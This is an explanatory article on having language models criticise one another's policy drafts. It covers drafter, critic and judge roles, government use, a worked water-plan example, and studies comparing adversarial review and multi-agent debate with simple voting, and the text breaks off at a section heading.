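# Language models as critics of one another's policy drafts, and whether they reason alike

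## What it means for language models to criticise a policy draft

A government department, think tank or individual analyst can ask one language model to draft a policy document and other models to criticise it. The first model, or the person in charge of the text, then revises the draft in response to their objections. People have long done this for one another as devil's advocates and red teams, and models make it practical to repeat on every draft. The aim is to expose mistakes and neglected options, which depends on the critics being different enough from the writer to notice what it missed.

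At least one head of government has already used language models for a basic form of this criticism. In an August 2025 interview reported in *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025), Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, said he often turned to tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite".

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts automatically. A user steers the trained model with a prompt, the text it receives before it begins to write, which can include questions, instructions and pasted documents. The same model can write a pension strategy in response to one prompt and a hostile review of that strategy in response to another.

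Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer has the model predict each next fragment of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and adjusts its parameters slightly after every prediction to make the right continuation more likely. The model learns both facts and habits of argument this way. For example, a model trained on thousands of government white papers will continue a half-written one with the usual headings and trade-offs.

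A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer refines it using examples of good answers, ratings of its replies by people or other models, and tasks whose results a program can check. This stage strongly influences how readily a model agrees with its user and how heavily it hedges, both of which matter in a critic. The International AI Safety Report attributes a growing share of recent gains in ability to post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

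### Drafter, critic and judge

The drafter is the model or person that writes and revises the document. The critic is a model instructed to find faults in a draft that it did not write, and several critics working on one draft form a panel. *Critique-RL* (2025), a method for training models to criticise, expresses these roles in symbols. Given a question $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ produces an answer $y = \pi_\theta(x)$. A second model, with parameters $\phi$, uses the question and answer to produce a critique $c = \pi_\phi(x, y)$, which should assess whether the answer is right and offer feedback that helps to correct it. The first model then uses the question, its answer and the critique to write a new answer $y' = \pi_\theta(x, y, c)$.

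A critic's hostility depends a good deal on its prompt. In the debate experiments of *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), each critic receives the name of the model whose answers it must examine and an instruction to point out "any hallucinations or inaccuracies in facts/reasoning" (a hallucination is something the model made up). The prompt never asks whether the critic agrees. The paper uses this wording to bias critics towards finding faults, real or not, on the theory that more adversarial pressure improves scrutiny.

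Some of the faults that such a critic reports will therefore not exist, so a judge, either a model or a person, must decide which objections the draft has to meet. In *Critique-RL*, a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones scores both $y$ and $y'$, and if the critique was worthless, the score does not rise. A twenty-year energy plan has no such verifier, so the judge must weigh each objection on its merits. A drafter who accepted every objection from a critic intent on finding faults could end up with a worse document than the first draft.

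### Plans that nobody can mark

A long-horizon policy document is a strategy, plan or rule whose main effects fall ten or more years after it is written. An infrastructure strategy may commit a country to reservoirs or power lines that take a decade to build and stay in service for several more. A pension reform that raises the retirement age for people now in their thirties will have most of its effects when they stop work. Climate strategies set a path for emissions to the middle of the century.

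Researchers usually test models on questions with known answers, so that they can count the errors before and after criticism. They cannot do this with a policy draft such as a plan to pay for old-age care in 2050, because much of what would make it right or wrong has yet to happen.

People also disagree about what the plan is for. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) uses the example of a government debating how to speed up a green energy transition. A serious proposal affects growth, equity, social structures and local cultures as well as emissions, and any of these effects may be good in one community and bad in another. A government cannot work out how much disruption in a mining town is acceptable by gathering more evidence about emissions. Palfrey (2026), in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, goes further and argues that AI cannot decide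 which questions are worth asking or which outcomes are worth pursuing. The stronger part of this argument is that in a democracy the choice belongs to citizens, however well a model might reason about it. As a claim about ability, the argument is doubtful, because models will rank outcomes for anyone who asks.

Finally, a plan's results arrive too late for the people who wrote it to learn from them. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, gives a British example with a much shorter horizon. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders in the community, and paid 21 private companies partly by results. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly,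 but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. If a two-year lag was enough to hide these problems, a twenty-year lag will hide far more. Gilbert, who ran the data science team at 10 Downing Street, adds that some policymakers choose horizons so long that those responsible have moved on before anyone can tell whether the policy worked.

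### How governments already use models

The best-documented British case is Consult, a tool that sorts the public's answers to government consultations into themes. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that in 2025 Consult processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in England and Wales in about two hours, at a cost of £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. It also reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours the tool, which had two chances to match where the groups had one. The gap was smaller on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when themes are missed or wrongly added. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups,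 and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

A larger test followed, on a consultation about disability benefits. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. Each reviewer saw the themes that Consult had assigned and changed them where necessary. Reviewers left 73% of the assignments unchanged (F1 score 0.816), whereas two reviewers of the same response chose identical themes 65% of the time (F1 score 0.710). The Incubator, the government unit that built the tool, concludes that Consult does at least as well as a human process. But part of the gap arises because both reviewers started from Consult's answer, and two people who separately edit the same starting point tend to end up further from each other than either is from where they began.

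Two details of that evaluation matter more for criticism than its headline result. Reviewers added 19,047 theme assignments and removed 6,498, so the disagreements were mostly about things Consult had left out. The Incubator takes this to mean that people lean towards inclusion, which may be true, but omissions are also what a quick check (the median was 19 seconds) is least likely to reveal. The evaluators also concede that the reviewer's label is not necessarily the correct one, because assigning themes is often subjective. There is certainly no single correct answer against which to judge a national strategy either.

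Other governments have used AI in work closer to the text of the law. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an Italian Senate system that groups similar amendments, and a New Zealand trial in which a model wrote first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. Alberta's government used AI in the initial drafting of a law, the Whisky Act. *Distilled Law, Part 2* (Mondaq) quotes the responsible minister, who thought this a suitable test because "there's no lives that are going to be lost". In Kazakhstan, members of parliament worked on a bill about children's online safety with a model built on more than 800,000 legal acts, which also flagged possible contradictions. Deputies and outside lawyers then revised its proposals, according to *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* (Qazinform). *The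 silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) cites officials who said that text from a language model has already entered an act of parliament in Britain.

Staff in the US Congress now write bills with Claude and ChatGPT. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico story in which an anonymous adviser to the office of lawyers who turn ideas into statute says the lawyers spend more time repairing these drafts than they would need to write them from scratch. The complaint is plausible given the office's workload, since its 78 attorneys prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024. The lawyers would welcome a model that could find the faults first.

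In preliminary survey data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of parliaments, 88% of parliaments reported using AI. Officials from 23 parliaments who met in Rome in May 2026 described the use as often informal and undeclared. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) covers both the data and the meeting. The final survey covered 118 chambers in 89 countries, and its text acknowledges that accountability for AI "remains largely unaddressed", a passage that Rey (2026) highlights in *Governance, Data, Technology*.

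The European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that accepts AI as a support for lawmaking but rules out letting it replace political responsibility, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Parliament is also building a platform that will give members access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*. A member could then ask models from all four developers to criticise the same draft.

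### Catching errors and widening views

One reason people may ask models to criticise a draft is to catch errors. This requires a standard to check the draft against, such as arithmetic, existing law, the evidence it cites or its own stated aim. In Estonia, for example, an AI error-finder built by a member of the public flagged a fault in gambling legislation that let online casinos escape tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Stokel-Walker reports that the prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider such tools. For catching errors, the best critic is the most accurate one, and a second critic helps if it catches errors the first one misses.

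The other aim is to widen the range of views by raising harms to people the draft overlooks, options it never listed, and reasons for rejecting its goal altogether. A critic can do this without showing that anything in the draft is false. Agreement among critics is also less informative here than it is for finding errors. If three models find the same sum wrong, the drafter has good reason to check it, but if all three recommend "phased implementation with stakeholder engagement", the drafter may have gained only one opinion.

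The same objection to a policy draft can identify an error or express a rival view, depending on the policy's aim. The British innovation foundation Nesta recalls that the first proposal for extending the charge on plastic bags in 2018/19 left out small retailers, a flaw that the government corrected before the policy took effect. The exemption was an error if the aim was to cut the use of bags everywhere. If the aim was also to spare corner shops the paperwork, it would have been a reasonable choice, and the objection to it a rival view. A judge has to know which kind of objection it is, because an error needs correcting, while a rival view requires a decision about what the policy should do.

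Some debates between language models are designed to bring out differing views instead of a single answer. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, point out that earlier debates between models mostly settled disagreement by majority vote. Their system gives each model a stakeholder's identity and an ethical framework, has the models argue over a policy, and reports any failure to agree as a finding, along with the reasons for each position. The results depend heavily on which stakeholders take part, since a view missing at the start cannot be recovered later. Yet a language model may propose the list of stakeholders if the user doesn't supply one. The paper warns that the underlying models' biases persist under the assigned identities and that nobody should treat the output as a public consultation. It describes the system but does not measure how closely its stakeholders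 resemble real ones.

Instructions can narrow the range of views just as quietly. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, had five experts and three kinds of software extract themes from 63 United Nations documents on AI. The experts noticed unstated assumptions in the texts, while the models missed important context. Turobov and Coyle used a model from 2024, so newer ones may well have closed some of that gap. Another result has less to do with the model's skill. One automated pipeline returned 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine. Whoever writes the merging rules decides which themes appear in the final list, and a drafter who tells critics what to look for has the same power over which objections they raise.

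Anyone who relies on such critics faces two questions. The first is whether criticism between models improves the analysis more than one model checking its own work would. The second is whether the critics really oppose one another or share a framing, meaning the same idea of what the problem is, which considerations count and which options are open. Criticism can improve a draft even when the critics share a framing. They might correct wrong dates and broken cross-references, yet all miss the assumption on which the plan rests.

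Gilbert, who argues for new tools in policymaking, says that policy nearly always fails because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed its flaws. A tireless critic would be one remedy. Her probation example only partly fits this diagnosis, because probation staff did object and the ministry went ahead anyway. There was no judge with a duty to answer their objections. She also describes having more than once watched four men from the same school settle a policy overnight in a room in Downing Street, with groupthink built in. Models from different companies also have much of their training in common, which could have a similar effect. Jonathan Aberman, who heads a company called Hupside, fears this effect across whole administrations. In Federal News Network's *What happens when everyone in government uses AI the same way?* (2026), he predicts that agencies that draw on the same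 AI-generated analysis will come to think alike, but he offers none of the measurements needed to support this.

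## How a draft goes through critique, dispute and revision

In a full cycle, the drafter accepts or rejects each of the critics' objections, and only the rejected ones go to the judge. After the revision, a stopping rule determines whether the new version goes back to the critics.

In an invented example, a city asks a language model to draft its water plan for the next 30 years. The city puts 180 million litres a day into its pipes, some of which leaks away. In the draft, this demand falls by 0.5% a year, to about 155 million litres, as households buy efficient appliances and the water company repairs pipes. The city's rivers and wells can supply 190 million litres a day in a dry year, which a warmer climate will reduce to 160 million. The model adds 10 million litres saved by repairing leaks, which brings supply to 170 million, comfortably above demand. The plan therefore releases a site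 reserved for a reservoir so that developers can build 2,000 homes there.

### Collecting the objections

Critics usually work separately at first, and some systems also hide the drafter's reasoning from them. In *CoWriter* (2026), a system for writing documents with a language model, the critic reads only the current text and a statement of the writer's goal. It can look up sources to check a claim, but it can't see the conversation that produced the draft. Suppose the user working on the water plan had told the drafter early on that new reservoirs were politically hopeless. A critic that had read this might never mention reservoirs. But a critic without the history will also raise points that the user has already dismissed for good reasons, and someone has to dismiss them again.

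A complaint on its own is hard to judge, so some systems make critics follow a format. In *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026), a system for improving technical documents, critics must rate each suggestion as critical, major or minor and explain why the design will fail without the change.

Two critics examine the water plan. One finds that the drafter has counted the leak repairs twice. Demand includes leaks, so the 10 million litres saved by repairing them are already part of the fall to 155 million and cannot also count as extra supply. The other critic objects to the forecast because hotter summers and new industry could slow the fall in demand to 0.3% a year, which would leave demand at 164.5 million litres. It recommends that the city keep the reservoir site.

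### Accepting, rejecting and judging

The drafter checks the arithmetic and accepts the objection about leaks. It rejects the objection about demand, arguing that water use in the city has fallen by 0.5% a year for 15 years and that the city needs the homes. This dispute goes to a judge.

What the judge concludes depends on whether the correction about leaks has already reached it, as the daily margins in the plan's final year show (in millions of litres):

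| | Leak repairs counted twice (supply 170) | Leak repairs counted once (supply 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand falls 0.5% a year, to 155 | surplus of 15 | surplus of 5 |
| Demand falls 0.3% a year, to 164.5 | surplus of 5.5 | shortage of 4.5 |

A judge who reads the original draft will find that the city has enough water even if the critic is right about demand, and will probably side with the drafter. With the correction, the slower fall in demand produces a shortage. But editing the draft during an argument could leave the participants arguing about different texts. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a procedure for checking computer code, freezes the draft until the critics have settled their objections. For the water plan, the simplest solution is to freeze the draft but give the judge a list of the corrections the drafter has accepted.

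The judge in TriAdReview can uphold the critic's suggestion, uphold the drafter's rejection or propose a compromise. A compromise for the water plan might keep the site for ten years and then review demand. The drafter's forecast for that point is about 171 million litres a day, and the critic's is about 175 million. If average demand over three years exceeded 173 million, the city would start on the reservoir, which takes 12 years to plan and build and so would open before the plan ends. Keeping the site would delay 2,000 homes by ten years. A model can calculate the threshold, but the city council must decide whether keeping the site is worth that delay.

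TriAdReview also gives the drafter a list of the suggestions it has rejected, so that the same argument doesn't return in every round. This saves time, but it could cause a mistake in a case like the water plan. If the drafter had rejected the objection about demand before anybody noticed the double counting, that objection would have been worth reconsidering.

### Did the cycle improve technical documents?

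Zhou and colleagues tested their system on five tasks: designing a software architecture, writing code, reviewing a proposal, auditing security and analysing requirements. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote the drafts. They instructed one critic, agnes-2.0-flash, to act as an engineering expert and "devil's advocate", and the other, mimo-v2.5-pro, to act as a "proposal destroyer" and look for ways the design could crash or lose data. They compared the full system, which ran for two rounds, with DeepSeek alone and with a version in which DeepSeek adopted every suggestion from a single critic. They ran each version five times on each task, for a total of 75 runs.

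Scoring models marked each document out of ten on each of five criteria: completeness, technical depth, feasibility, novelty and clarity. DeepSeek alone averaged 23.8 out of 50, the version with one critic averaged 24.7, and the full system averaged 26.2, 10.1% more than DeepSeek alone. Scores rose most for security audits (27.6%), followed by code (20.8%) and architecture (15.6%). They hardly changed for proposal reviews (−0.8%) and fell 7.5% for requirements analyses. Each run of the full system cost $0.117, about seven times as much as a single draft.

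The main scorer, however, was DeepSeek v4 Pro, which had written every document. A second scorer, mimo, was one of the critics, and the average score it gave rose only from 29.4 to 30.2, a gain of 2.7% that was not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the true improvement lies between the two scorers' figures, but both models helped produce the documents and may be wrong in the same direction. No people rated the documents.

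The comparison also cannot separate the value of criticism by other models from the value of a second attempt, because DeepSeek, working alone, produced one draft and never revised it. A user with the same budget could instead have asked DeepSeek for seven drafts and kept the best one.

The judging arrangement also has a weakness, because DeepSeek, the drafter, judged some of its own refusals. Zhou and colleagues call the arrangement triangular because a model outside the dispute is supposed to settle it. Mimo did so when DeepSeek rejected a suggestion from agnes, but when DeepSeek rejected one from mimo, DeepSeek was also the judge. The drafter won 123 of the 212 disputes (58%), the critics won 32 (15.1%), and 57 (26.9%) ended in compromise. Zhou and colleagues don't separate these verdicts by judge, so readers can't tell how often the drafter won because it was also the judge.

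Finally, the critics received only the first 3,000 characters of each document, or roughly 500 words. For the water plan, that would cover the summary and perhaps the opening of the first chapter. The forecast with the double counting would come much later, so neither critic would receive it.

### What a plan loses when critics cut it

The requirements analysis is the task most like a policy plan, because it has to list everything a system must do. Its completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of ten. According to Zhou and colleagues, the devil's advocate recommended removing necessary parts, and the text shrank by an average of 17% over the rounds. They conclude that adversarial review helps when a first draft contains too much but harms documents that have to be comprehensive.

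That explanation doesn't fit the security audits, which gained 1.6 points for completeness. It seems more likely that revision pushes a document towards whatever the critics are told to look for. A "proposal destroyer" looks for failures, which a good security audit should list. A devil's advocate asked to challenge an inventory of requirements will find some to challenge.

Doctors' notes show the opposite drift. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised notes written from transcripts of consultations. Its standard for completeness rewarded listing every fact in the transcript. A model judged 176 of 183 revised notes more complete than before. In 165 cases, though, the revised note shared less wording with the reference note for the same consultation, because the reference notes were selective. Overlap in wording is a crude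 measure of quality, but the notes clearly moved away from the kind of document the system was meant to imitate.

A water plan has to deal with droughts, floods, ageing pipes, the health of rivers and households that cannot pay their bills. A critic told to simplify the plan could easily call help with bills a distraction from the main goal of securing supply. Cutting that help would make the plan shorter and clearer, and a scorer might reward it for that, but readers could easily miss the omission.

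Some cuts are also much harder to reverse than others. If the city finds in ten years that residents need help with bills, it can set up a scheme in about a year. A reservoir takes 12 years to build, and by then there may be houses on the site. So a deletion deserves at least as much scrutiny as an addition. A drafter can list the plan's duties before the first round, check each new version against the list, and send any proposal to drop a duty to the judge, even if the drafter agrees with it.

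When Zhou and colleagues told Reviewer A, the devil's advocate, to look for missing requirements instead, the gap narrowed, but DeepSeek alone still scored higher.

### Revision can undo earlier work

The drafter can damage a document while revising it, even when every objection is sound and the judge rules well. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five research agents, which are programs that search the web and write long reports with citations. A model acting as a user asked for changes, such as adding a missing topic or altering the layout. The agents made more than 90% of the changes, but they also spoiled between 16% and 28% of the material that the previous version had covered properly, depending on the agent. They did damage even when asked only to change the formatting.

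Over several rounds, the agents also lost changes users had asked for earlier. After the first request, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research satisfied 90% of the points the user had raised. By the fourth version, only 66% of all the points raised so far were in place. In the water plan, a model adding the ten-year review of demand could bring back the old supply figure, and a council reading only the latest version would not know that anyone had corrected it.

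The agents did less damage when Chen and colleagues put several requests into one message, which is a reason to finish judging before revising and to give the drafter all the rulings together. Using a separate model only for the edits also helped, reducing the share of spoiled material from 29.6% to 10.7% with OpenAI's agent. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 30 percentage points with the separate editor, compared with 22 after an ordinary revision. Most of these agents ran on models from 2025, and current ones probably edit more carefully. Comparing each version with the last still takes little enough effort to be worth doing.

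### When to stop

TriAdReview stops after two rounds unless the user sets a different number. Qiu and Gill's procedure ends when the critics find nothing wrong on their first pass through a version. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests stopping once the difference between successive versions has stayed small for several rounds. It reports that when models repeatedly rewrote their own texts, the changes shrank quickly before levelling off.

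This rule saves money, but a draft can stop changing while its main fault remains. If no critic questions the demand forecast, the water plan will stop changing after two or three rounds that improve only its headings and sentences.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared several rules for when a writer and a critic should stop revising, using 60 questions with known answers. The first draft scored at least as well as the sixth and used 86% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A hypothetical rule that always picked the best version would have scored 0.115 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the usual practice of taking the sixth. Part of that advantage is probably luck, because the study used the same noisy score to pick the best version and to measure it. The study also used a small model and short questions, and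 short questions leave much less room for improvement than a thirty-year plan does. Still, the last version may not be the best, and a drafter who keeps every version can return to an earlier one.

Long documents seem to gain more from the first few rounds. The program in *HLER* (2026) writes economics papers and revises them in response to a reviewing model. Across 12 papers, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 out of ten to 5.9 after one revision and to 6.3 in the final versions, usually after two or three rounds. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. The same model wrote the objections and gave the scores, so some of the rise may show only that the papers came to suit that reviewer.

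TriAdReview's scorer gave the reverse result, with novelty scores rising more than those for any other quality (by 1.1 points). Both numbers come from models that took part in the process, and they leave it unclear whether rounds of criticism make a document more original or only tidier. Originality matters more than clarity to a drafter who wants critics to supply overlooked options.

### Microsoft's two versions

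Microsoft sells a shorter form of the cycle in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. In March 2026 it added a mode called Critique for customers in its early-access programme. According to the Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), one model plans the research, searches for sources and writes a draft. A second model then checks that the sources are reliable, the report covers the request and the citations support the key claims, and writes an improved version. Microsoft's support page lists GPT as the drafter and Claude as the reviewer. The company also plans to let GPT review Claude's drafts, according to TradingPedia's *Microsoft Expands Copilot With Multi-Model AI Access* (2026).

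A reviewer that writes the final version has much of an author's power, although Microsoft promises on its blog that the review does not turn the reviewer into "a second author". Microsoft describes no step at which GPT could contest a change or a judge could rule on it. The user receives a finished report. If GPT had drafted the water plan, Claude could have replaced the 0.5% fall in demand with 0.3%, and the council might never learn that the two models had disagreed about the most important number in the plan.

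Council shows the user such a disagreement. GPT and Claude each write a complete report on the same question, and a third model summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. Microsoft says the user can read both reports in full. Neither model criticises the other, so the user has to judge between the reports. Council is probably the better mode for a plan whose central assumption is uncertain, because the user would see both forecasts.

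Microsoft measured Critique with DRACO, a test that Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, built mainly at the AI search company Perplexity. It consists of 100 research tasks adapted from requests by Perplexity's users. Domain experts helped to write a marking scheme for each task, with an average of 39 criteria, about half of which concern factual accuracy. A judge model decides whether a report meets each criterion $i$. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$, which is negative for faults such as false claims, and the score is

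$$\text{score} = \max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} w_i}{\sum_i \max(0, w_i)}\right)\right) \times 100\%.$$

TechRadar's *Microsoft and OpenAI are making AI research tools smarter* gives Microsoft's Critique a score of 57.4% and calls it "13.8% higher", which can be misread as a lead of almost 14 points. The lead was 7.0 points, or 13.9% of the 50.4 scored by the best earlier system, Perplexity's own. These figures hold only for one judge, GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three that Zhong and colleagues tried. With Gemini-3-Pro as judge, the same Perplexity system scored 70.5, so comparing that number with Microsoft's 57.4 would wrongly suggest that Critique had done worse. Later results vary just as much with the judge. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a table of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% with one judge and 58.8% with another.

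The seven-point lead also comes from comparing two whole products, with different search tools and instructions, so it doesn't show how much the review step contributed. When Microsoft compared Researcher with and without Critique, the review added 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. This suggests the reviewer accounts for less than half of the lead over Perplexity. The gains were statistically significant except in two of the ten subject areas, one of which was academic research. Microsoft did not publish a comparison in which GPT reviewed its own draft, so the gain could come from using a different model as the reviewer or simply from reviewing the draft at all.

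DRACO is also an easier test than a long-term plan, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks where several experts would agree on what makes a good answer. Experts could agree that the water plan counts leak repairs twice, but they would have more trouble agreeing on whether the city should sell the site.

*Multi-Agent System for Cognitive Work Automation Using an Adversarial Review Panel* (Kayande and Hartney, 2026), which Google lists among its publications, describes a related design. A panel of models criticises a draft in the roles of different people, the system automatically revises the draft using their feedback, and human staff make the final check. Kayande and Hartney expect this to make documents more rigorous and quicker to produce, but their abstract gives no measurements.

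### When a test can settle the dispute

Computer code, unlike a policy draft, can be run to check whether it works. Qiu and Gill used copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three roles. One wrote the code, a second listed faults in it, and a third checked that list for false alarms and missed bugs. The two reviewing copies exchanged comments until they agreed, before the writer edited the code. The final code was then run against tests that the models could not see.

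The writer alone solved 77% of 105 programming problems. It still solved 77% when it criticised its own code or when one separate critic was added, and 75% when two critics worked independently. Three independent critics, with a fourth copy to combine their reviews, raised the figure to 82%. A critic and a checker that answered each other raised it to 87%, using two reviewing copies instead of four.

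The same pair then did worse than a single critic at reviewing real software changes, where Qiu and Gill compared the comments with those of human reviewers. In one case the checker found a real bug that the critic had missed, but gave in when the critic replied confidently without pointing to any code. Qiu and Gill responded by requiring the checker either to quote code that contradicts the critic or to label its objection as a concern. The critic must then quote code that confirms the bug or rules it out. This rule raised the pair's score from 0.457 to 0.533 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of the four methods they compared.

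The procedure fixed 75.2% of 500 real faults in published software, compared with 71.6% for the writer alone, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. It also caused new failures. In one task, the critic raised the possibility that a user might call a certain function separately. Nobody had asked for that feature, but the checker let the point pass, the writer added the feature, and the new code failed the tests. A policy draft can grow in the same way if the writer adds a paragraph for each plausible "what if", but it has no tests to expose the unneeded additions.

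The evidence rule works well for the objection about leaks, because the critic can quote the two places where the 10 million litres appear. It does not work for the objection about demand. The critic cannot prove by quotation that people will use more water in 25 years, nor can the drafter rule it out, because the 15 years of falling use are evidence about the past. Keeping only proven objections would remove this one, and the reservoir site with it. It would be better to print the objection beside the forecast, with the figure of 173 million litres that could be used after ten years to judge which was closer.

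## What changes when models argue with one another

Some systems go beyond one objection and a reply by having models argue for several rounds. Each model can change its answer after reading what the others wrote. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, where each model is an agent. A policy drafter might hope that weak objections will fail under questioning and that good ones will persuade the other models. Most tests of whether this happens use questions with known answers.

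### How a debate runs

There is no agreed definition of multi-agent debate, as Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, found when they reviewed 141 studies of it. They count a procedure as debate only if two or more models work on the same task and can put opposing arguments to one another over several rounds. One-way feedback doesn't qualify, which rules out Microsoft's Critique, where the drafting model never answers its reviewer. In most of the studies, every model reads the full text of every other model's last answer, and a vote settles the matter. Researchers adopted this design by convention, according to Motger and colleagues, without comparing it systematically with the alternatives. (Debates that two models stage for a judge have a different purpose and belong to the next section.)

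Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the standard procedure as a rule. Each of $N$ models receives a question $q$. Model $i$ gives an opening answer with its reasons, $g_i^0$. In each later round $t$ it receives the question again, along with its own previous answer and everyone else's, and answers afresh:

$$g_i^{t} \sim l_i\big(q,\ g_i^{t-1},\ \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i}\big).$$

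Here $l_i$ is the model, and $\sim$ means that its output is partly random, so the same input can produce different answers. After the last round $T$, the most common answer among $g_1^T, \dots, g_N^T$ becomes the final answer. In each round, the model is prompted to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and update its answer, a much gentler instruction than telling a critic to find faults.

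Suppose three models must work out how much spare water the city in the earlier example will have in the final year of its plan. The plan's forecasts give 5 million litres a day, but the first draft included the leak repairs twice, which gave 15. Model A answers 5. Models B and C repeat the draft's figure, so a vote now would return 15. In the first round of debate, B reads A's explanation that the demand forecast already includes the repairs, checks it and switches to 5, while C stays at 15. In the second round, C reads that the other two models answered 5 and switches too, so a vote returns the correct figure.

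Under the same rule, A could instead read two answers of 15 in the first round and switch, leaving no one to defend the right answer. Both debates end in unanimous agreement, so a drafter who sees only the final vote cannot tell them apart.

The procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Using GPT-3.5-generation models, they reported better results than a single model on arithmetic, reasoning and short biographies, and better results than a majority vote. They also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", and that prompts making each one more likely to keep its own solution led to longer debates and better answers. These gains made the method popular, and most later work has tried to establish where they came from.

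### Debate against a simple vote

A debate among three models over three rounds produces nine answers, so comparing its result with a single answer credits the argument with the benefit of eight extra attempts. It is fairer to compare the debate with the most common of nine independent answers to the same question, a method called self-consistency. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time, even though no model has read another's answer.

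Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) from eleven vendors. They chose small models because the strongest ones answer nearly every question in these tests correctly, which leaves little for debate to improve. For each model they compared a single answer, a three-round debate among three copies, and a vote over nine independent answers. The figures are average percentages correct, which for the biographies means the share of checkable claims that were true.

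| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Short biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the school maths, academic and commonsense questions. It made almost no difference on arithmetic, where a single answer was already right 91% of the time, and added only one point on biographies, where there was plenty of room to improve. It did not beat the nine answers by a meaningful margin on any task, and it did clearly worse on commonsense questions and biographies. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each model had to reread the others' answers in every round.

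Most of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten mixed panels, accuracy rose from 84.6% for the opening answers to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. A drafter who wants critics to read one another's objections can probably stop after one exchange.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates had silently overflowed the models' context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before they corrected this and matched it afterwards. The same problem may partly explain some earlier findings against debate.

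Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, build a theory on that limit. If a model has a window of $W$ tokens, a question that takes up $q$, a fixed overhead of $c$, and $n-1$ colleagues whose messages average $m$ tokens, the space left for its own reasoning is

$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c.$$

If each model in a debate has an 8,000-token window that must hold a 500-token question, 100 tokens of overhead and a 900-token message from every other model, a panel of three leaves each model 5,600 tokens for reasoning. A panel of eight leaves 1,100, which may be too few to finish a hard problem. Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons that gave both methods the same window and number of models. Debate was significantly better in only 0.5%.

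The gap nearly disappeared when the context window was large. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that Wunderlich and others found the opposite order when each model had its own window. Current leading models can take in a long policy draft and several critiques of it without running out of room, so for a government department these findings mainly bear on cost.

Other evidence is more favorable to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. Debate might therefore be useful for some kinds of question, if people could identify them in advance.

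### Why the average need not rise

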